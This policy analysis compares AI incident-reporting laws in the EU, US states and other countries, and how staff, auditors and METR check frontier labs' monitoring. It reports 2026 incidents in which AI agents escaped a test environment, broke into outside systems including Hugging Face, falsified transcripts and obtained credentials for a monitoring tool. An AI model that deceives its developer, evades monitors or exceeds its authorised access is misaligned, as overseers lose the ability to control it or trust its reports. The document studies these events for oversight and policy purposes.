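In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single reporting point as part of the Digital Omnibus, but the EU did not adopt it in 2026. The Digital Omnibus is a wider package than the similarly named regulation on AI that took effect in July 2026. The reporting point would take reports under the GDPR, NIS 2, DORA and two other laws, but the AI Act isn't among the laws listed in BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a machine-written summary. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal would change how NIS 2 reports are submitted but not the duty to report or the information required.

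France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), arguing that it would add complexity and weaken companies' trust in national response teams. They also warned that storing every country's vulnerabilities in one place would be a serious security risk. There is a similar concern about the AI Office's files, which may describe how to get around the safeguards of the most capable models.

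On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' joint position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states prefer national entry points to an EU portal, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had no position yet, and in December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the largest political group had paused the Parliament's talks. Even under the Commission's original plan, Fennick would have had to send its report to the AI Office separately.

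### Premature reports and early notice

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, argues that the different timelines force companies to file premature updates instead of fixing incidents. The association wants one template, a common 72-hour deadline for a substantive report, and a reporting period that starts only once a company has confirmed the incident. It also wants the single reporting point to cover reports under the AI Act.

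The complaint is justified for Halden, which has to send three notices in three days, when it knows least and its staff are busiest. The complaint is weaker for AI providers, because three of the Code's four deadlines are longer than 72 hours and the first report is allowed to be incomplete. A shared form would still save work without delaying any reports. The six governments that opposed the portal also want deadlines and templates to be better aligned.

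Waiting for confirmation is riskier because the company partly controls when confirmation happens. People can also be slow to draw the conclusion even when they have most of the facts, as OpenAI's responders were on 27 June.

The benefit of early notice depends on what the recipient does with it. Under NIS 2, a national response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer guidance if the victim asks. The six governments see this assistance as central to reporting. The Code doesn't give the AI Office an equivalent task, so Fennick's report on 8 March does little to help Halden directly.

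An early report could help the next victim. A criminal who loses access to Fennick's model can take the same planning program to a competitor's, and the AI Office can warn that competitor only if it knows about the incident. Early reporting also lets the Office ask for logs while they still exist. For break-ins and infrastructure failures, where the attacker may still be active, reporting early seems worthwhile even if the report is incomplete. The case for speed is much weaker for something like a single discriminatory decision by a hiring tool, and the Code already allows 15 days for that.

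## Incident reporting duties in US states and other countries

New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours, which is faster than the EU's Code requires for anything except a failure of critical infrastructure. But their laws and California's cover far fewer events than the Code does, and a report under them can be a few sentences long. Only California's law was in force during the incidents of 2026.

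### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel to the vetoed bill that tries to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

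The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started a training run they intend to be that large. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models in the EU's strictest tier fall outside the California law. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

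SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but it sets a penalty only for large developers. A start-up with rich investors but little revenue could train a very capable model, fail to report an incident and owe no fine under the law.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
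- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count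 as property damage.

California's reporting threshold is lower than the EU's in at least one respect. If a company loses control of a model and somebody breaks a finger as a result, the company has to report it in California, whereas the EU's definition requires serious harm to health. But California's statute doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a robot that hit someone was merely malfunctioning.

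A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an escaped model is about to hurt someone for the first time, the deadline doesn't clearly apply unless the model also deceived its developer.

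The report needs four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Under the Code, Fennick must send at least four reports about the break-in at Halden and eventually explain the root cause. If the same event were reportable in California, one paragraph could be enough, and the state might never learn why the safeguards failed.

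A large developer that doesn't report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue. The same penalty applies if a company breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A promise in the framework to report more than the statute requires is therefore enforceable. This makes such promises more useful, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

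### Confidential summaries about internal deployment

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The state can therefore learn about unreleased models even if no incident has occurred.

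California's incident rules don't depend on whether a model has been released either. A model counts as a frontier model because of the computation used to train it, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. EU lawyers' disagreement about unreleased models therefore barely arises in California.

SB 53's requirement to summarise "any" assessment of the risks of internal use is weak because the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. A company's framework has to describe how it assesses these risks, but a company that assesses little has little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules like this can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, and they would require a minimum standard.

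The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need may see them. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the federal government but has no such provision for the summaries. Illinois's law has the same gap, while New York's expressly allows its office to share them with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find such limits hard to understand, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

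### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four kinds of reportable incident and its thresholds for developers and for catastrophic risk, but changed the deadlines, recipients and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
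| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the period starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that an incident has happened, or on learning enough to reasonably believe so | On learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
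| Summaries about internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |

The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have required companies to alert the attorney general within 72 hours if a model was stolen, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, which used much of California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline, but companies must report a theft only if someone dies or is injured.

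Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a company that trains and tests a model entirely in California wouldn't have to report an incident with it to New York. But the new office can write its own rules, and the Act explicitly allows it to require more information after an incident. New York could therefore get much fuller reports than California without passing another law.

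Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, and most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The act gives no separate date for incident reports, so that duty presumably also starts on 1 January 2027.

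New York and Illinois also have a better rule than California about when the reporting period starts. Their "reasonable belief" test prevents a company from gaining time by delaying a formal decision about whether an incident happened. New York's law also lists a formal determination as a starting point, but presumably the earlier of the two counts, because otherwise the test would have no effect. California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a developer there could claim that it hadn't discovered an incident until its investigation ended.

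Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws effectively create a national standard, because developers operate their models across the country. If so, 72 hours will become the normal deadline, since companies have little reason to run a slower process just for California.

### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

No federal statute, executive order or court ruling appears to have displaced the three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. xAI has challenged a different California law, which makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.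 The appeal could matter for SB 53, which also compels companies to disclose information.

Congress is a more serious threat to the state laws. Lawmakers produced at least three proposals in 2026:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with federal incident reporting and a three-year restriction on state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state rules.
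- In July, they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and is listed as pending there in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

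The FRONTIER Act is the most direct threat to the state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that the sponsor's summary lists all three state laws among those it would displace. The post also notes that the bill doesn't tie the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws would stay displaced and companies might have no duty to report. It suggests that adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

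California and New York may designate a federal rule that is at least about as strict as their own, and a company can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits. A company that chooses to follow a designated federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law.

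### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in under these laws. They discuss all three, but only California's was in force. Their argument is simple for most of the definition. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The damage was also far below $1 billion.

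The last category is deception, which requires the incident to meet three conditions. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information, but the agents may also have just been using every available way to solve the task. They think the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm, far from the mass casualties or damage the statute describes.

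More evidence about deception came out later. METR found that some agents had falsified their transcripts, and agents had also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. If an agent had used such credentials to pass itself off as something else and avoid the monitors, that would come close to what the statute describes.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents seem to have been trying mostly to fool an automated scorer, and that scoring a test isn't obviously the same as controlling or monitoring a model. OpenAI says its monitors' logs stayed intact, and it is unclear whether deception "to subvert" controls includes failed attempts. Breaking out of the test environment certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deception.

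Arnold and Llerena may be too cautious about catastrophic risk. The statute requires showing that risk increased, not that a large loss occurred. It names autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. OpenAI also cited the incident as a reason for pausing some of its training in August, which would make it awkward to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. But stealing material for a test is far less serious than doing $1 billion of damage, and a court might want evidence that the models could have done that much damage.

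The break-in was probably a borderline case, with deception as the weakest part of the argument for reporting. If OpenAI found the falsified records only during its investigation, the 15 days would arguably have started then, not in July. The public can't check the state's files for a report from OpenAI, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The other known incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in four cases, but the company found no attempt at concealment, which rules out deception if its finding is right. The public accounts of the Medicare and RubyGems cases include neither an injury nor an attempt to deceive OpenAI. In the first year of California's law, AI agents from two companies broke into outside organisations several times, but on the public facts, none of these events clearly had to be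 reported to the state.

### Why legislators set the bar so high

The California Legislature included some of its reasons in the statute. It wanted to balance the technology's benefits against material risks, and to warn policymakers about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. This explains why the law covers so few companies, but it is a weaker reason for covering so few incidents, since those companies can easily write a short report. The legislature also hoped that reports would help the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge, but three of the four categories of reportable incident apply only after someone has been hurt or something has been destroyed.

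Politics probably explains much of the rest. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, and in New York the threat of a veto helped remove the duty to report a theft that caused no injuries. It may well be better to pass a narrow law than to have a broader one fail.

There are also practical reasons to set a high threshold for reporting. As with near misses in the EU, too many reports could overwhelm a small office, especially one with little AI expertise. Companies might also test their models less aggressively if they had to report every strange result.

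Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more events but provide less information about most of them. At a minimum, they want companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. Beyond that, they would base the duty on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Such events include unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that companies often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated, so it makes little sense to require companies to determine this before the first report.

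They suggest several ways to keep the cost down:

- only the most severe incidents would need a rapid report;
- many others, including events like the Hugging Face break-in, could go into periodic reports;
- if writing a report would get in the way of containing an incident, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later;
- companies could combine and anonymise some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems.

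In return, agencies would get the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the break-in show how little information current reports contain. They wanted to know, for instance, how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and what safeguards it would have in place before restarting. The August technical report answered many of these questions, but OpenAI published it voluntarily.

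The case for a lower reporting threshold is convincing because the reports are so short, but the rule is hard to write. "Unexpected" behaviour is at least as vague as "deception", so a cautious company could report every odd transcript while a careless one reported nothing. A list of concrete events would be easier to apply. It could include the theft of model weights, a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and a model disabling its own monitoring. Such a list would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to decide what the agents intended.

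### One theft under five sets of rules

Suppose Fennick discovers on 1 February 2027 that a hacker has copied the weights of its released model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy. Assume that the model and Fennick's revenue are large enough for all three state laws to apply in full.

| Rules | Does Fennick have to report the theft? | If someone is later hurt because of the theft |
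|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, by 6 February, if the Code's wider list of incidents applies | Within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health |
| EU AI Act without the Code | Probably not | "Without undue delay", if the harm is serious |
| California, SB 53 | No | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Within 72 hours |

The value of the stolen weights doesn't make the theft a catastrophic event under the state laws, even though it could easily exceed $1 billion and the laws count intangible property. The loss has to come from something the model does, such as evading control, and here a person stole the weights. It is also doubtful that copying the weights counts as a loss of property.

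If the model had copied itself out by fooling Fennick's monitors, Fennick would very likely have to report the incident in all three states, because the model would have deceived its developer and shown that it could escape. The Code treats the two cases alike, which is more sensible because a stolen model with its safeguards removed is dangerous whoever took it.

California's legislators used a wider definition of a critical safety incident for SB 53's whistleblower protections than for companies' duty to report. The wider definition includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property.

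The right-hand column of the table is also overstated, because Fennick may never be able to connect an injury with the theft. The state laws would then never require a report, even though Fennick had known about the theft from the first day.

### Other countries and the OECD

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of state and international rules for advanced AI, finds that nearly all of the rules require companies to secure their models, and many, but not all, require incident reports. Reporting deadlines vary widely.

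South Korea has the closest equivalent among the other large Asian economies. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers whose models exceed a computation threshold of 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report to the science ministry on how they do this. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident, so it resembles the Code's monitoring rules more than its reporting rules.

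China relies on cybersecurity and content rules, which set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover. A break-in by an AI agent could fall under the cybersecurity rules if it did enough damage. If a model deceived its developer without breaking into anything or producing illegal content, the provider probably wouldn't have to report it under either set of rules.

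Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights. The act contains no penalties and no duty to report incidents. At the start of 2026, the UK also had no incident reporting duty specific to AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements. Companies in the UK do have to report some events under data protection and network security law.

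Australia had a similar approach, and the Medicare breach exposed a weakness in it. Australian privacy law generally requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a breach, but it can't do so until it knows about the breach, and the government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until months later. Information Age reported in November that the government was planning tougher AI rules in response.

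The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to make incident reports comparable across borders. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 pieces of information that a report can include, seven of which are mandatory for anyone using the framework. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. The framework is voluntary, but if regulators adopted it, a company could fill in one form for an incident that it has to report in the EU, California and New York.

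## How staff and outside reviewers check a provider's monitoring

Even with a common reporting form, the company would still fill it in and decide what to log, which alerts staff may close, how severe an event was and whether it meets a legal definition. A regulator that receives no report can't easily tell whether no incident happened, nobody noticed one, or somebody noticed one and classified it as something else.

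In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board. Responders saw this again on 27 June, but the public heard about neither sighting until August. A company's own staff, the auditors and evaluators it pays, and independent investigators can check its account of itself.

### Staff who report problems

Employees often see a problem first, and they also have the most to lose by reporting it. Measure 8.3 of the Code requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives seven example indicators:

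- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's Framework to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the Framework;
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
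- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The surveys are probably the most useful of these indicators. If nobody at Fennick uses its reporting channel, staff may have no concerns or they may be afraid to raise them, and an anonymous survey can help show which. But the indicators are only examples, and Measure 8.3 doesn't require a company to publish its survey results. It is also unclear whether the wording on retaliation covers someone who goes to a newspaper instead of an authority.

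EU law gives stronger protection. The 2019 whistleblower directive forbids employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people for reporting certain breaches of EU law. An employer that dismisses someone who reported a breach must prove it had another reason. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act and has applied since 2 August 2026.

The Code's chairs recommended in July 2025 that the AI Office open its own channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. On 24 November 2025 the Commission launched a tool that lets whistleblowers write to the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions. But for the first eight months, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act couldn't rely on the protection of the EU's whistleblower directive. Member states also apply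 the directive through their own laws, so it may give little protection to an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that a frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for disclosing a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation. Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and generally share reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

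The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's on-call responders might qualify, but a researcher who happened to see the message board probably wouldn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It would also be hard to argue that one wrongly dismissed alert amounted to a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

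Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published how many people have used these channels. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to report anonymised information every year about the disclosures it has reviewed.

### Resignations and public warnings

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk.

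By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Many people who stayed are worried too. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down and promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. It isn't clear whether this was related to Coxon's resignation.

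Robinson's criticism is the most relevant to monitoring, because a person who writes a company's safety reports learns what they include and omit. But as reported, both Robinson and Coxon gave a judgement about a company without evidence of a particular incident. A dated report about one closed alert would give a regulator much more to investigate.

Staff who resign also lose access to the evidence. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. If many did, the companies might come under more pressure, but they would lose the employees most likely to report a problem.

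### Internal audit and paid assurance

An ordinary employee sees one part of the company, while an internal auditor can ask to see all of it. To tell the board whether the monitoring works, the auditor would check:

- whether the monitors ran on every model, test and product that they were supposed to cover;
- whether staff, or the models themselves, could alter the logs;
- why staff closed alerts or lowered their severity;
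- whether the company recorded its near misses and reported the incidents it had to report;
- whether it finished the promised repairs before restarting work.

Suppose Fennick's staff closed 2,000 alerts last year, and its auditor re-examines 50 of them at random. If staff were wrong about one alert in ten, the auditor has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If they were wrong about one in a hundred, the chance is only about 40 percent, even though staff would have closed 20 alerts about real problems. The auditor should therefore look at more of the alerts that could have been dangerous. A sample of alerts can't reveal activity that never raised an alert, so the auditor should also stage harmless misbehaviour and see whether anyone responds.

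OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published any internal audit of their monitoring. The closest example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by Hubinger and another employee, and an external review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

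Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. Even so, METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. An audit would be harder to game if the auditor took the logs directly from the company's systems instead of relying on what managers provided by choice.

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers that lasted 11 months, and it retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, as a security blog describes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An audit should find this kind of failure, because checking that a safeguard runs where it is supposed to is routine audit work. A check every three months would probably have caught the gap much sooner.

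Anthropic itself disclosed the mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted this in the company's favour and called the 186-page report a moderately positive update, assuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't yet used its power to request an outside review.

Companies can also pay outsiders for assurance. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that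 there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Independence is the obvious difficulty. The Code defines outsiders as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. If much of Anthropic's money goes to Accenture, the evaluators' budget will depend on the company they evaluate. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law specifies much of what they must check and whom they must tell. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it useful experience and another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

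### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In late July, METR urged companies to let independent researchers investigate serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI agreed to an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment apart from free API credits.

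OpenAI set strict limits, which METR describes in its report:

- the investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems;
- they answered seven agreed questions, none of them about whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs were adequate;
- they couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was closed to its own researchers too;
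- they could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves;
- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The only independent investigation of the break-in did not examine OpenAI's monitoring or escalation. The detailed account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR did not see that account before OpenAI published it and was not asked to confirm it.

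The original plan was for a single two-day visit. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they also had an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one of the investigators as writing that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" after this. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they might have published a significantly different account.

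The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and versions of this AI model had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying, but couldn't rule it out.

METR also disclosed a source of bias among its staff, who knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but METR stands by its conclusions. Jackson and Ford object that a company with a large financial interest in the result chose both the investigators and what they saw. They are right, although OpenAI eventually shared much more data than it had at first, and METR knew of no important redactions beyond those it described.

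### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic several times, with increasing access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its agents, and found weaknesses that current models would struggle to exploit (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

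Two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how the terms of reviewers' access affect what the public learns. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

The November review drew on far more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought these models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early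 warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

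The estimates are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. But doubled progress is one of the tests for Anthropic's threshold, and someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was more confident than it was. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

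Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review. It could tell readers that a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted.

### Why companies withhold evidence

Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two broader reasons: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from its agents' reasoning.

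Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he has apparently taken the post back from Jared Kaplan. The chief science officer would then no longer also hold that post.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could help less careful companies move faster. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more in a given case. It would help if companies had to justify each redaction to someone with no stake in the company who could see the redacted material.

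Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders need the evidence, not just an evaluator's verdict. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Publishing the evidence would let competitors learn which safeguards work and bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development. It would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

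According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices since October with company equipment and employee-like access, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR should see more of Anthropic's daily work under this arrangement, but whether the public learns more depends on how much Anthropic has METR redact.

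### What each check could have caught

| Check | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporting | Low, though the law limits retaliation | Detailed, but mostly about their own work | Hours or days | Limited by confidentiality; the law protects some disclosures |
| Internal audit | Moderate; auditors answer to the board, but the company pays them | Potentially everything | Six to eight weeks for a quick review | The company normally decides |
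| Paid outside assurance | Depends on the contract and on who else pays | Comparable to an employee's at Anthropic | Potentially continuous | No standard yet |
| Independent investigation by METR | Higher; no fee, but METR needs the company's invitation and goodwill | Whatever the company agrees to share | 4 weeks at OpenAI, about 12 at Anthropic | METR publishes its own conclusions; the company can redact |

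The known failures of 2026 called for different checks.

| Failure | Staff | Internal audit or paid assurance | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders didn't act on the message board in May | **Best chance**, since a team had seen it | Only if auditors were looking for unrecorded near misses | Unlikely; METR's pilot review had ended in March |
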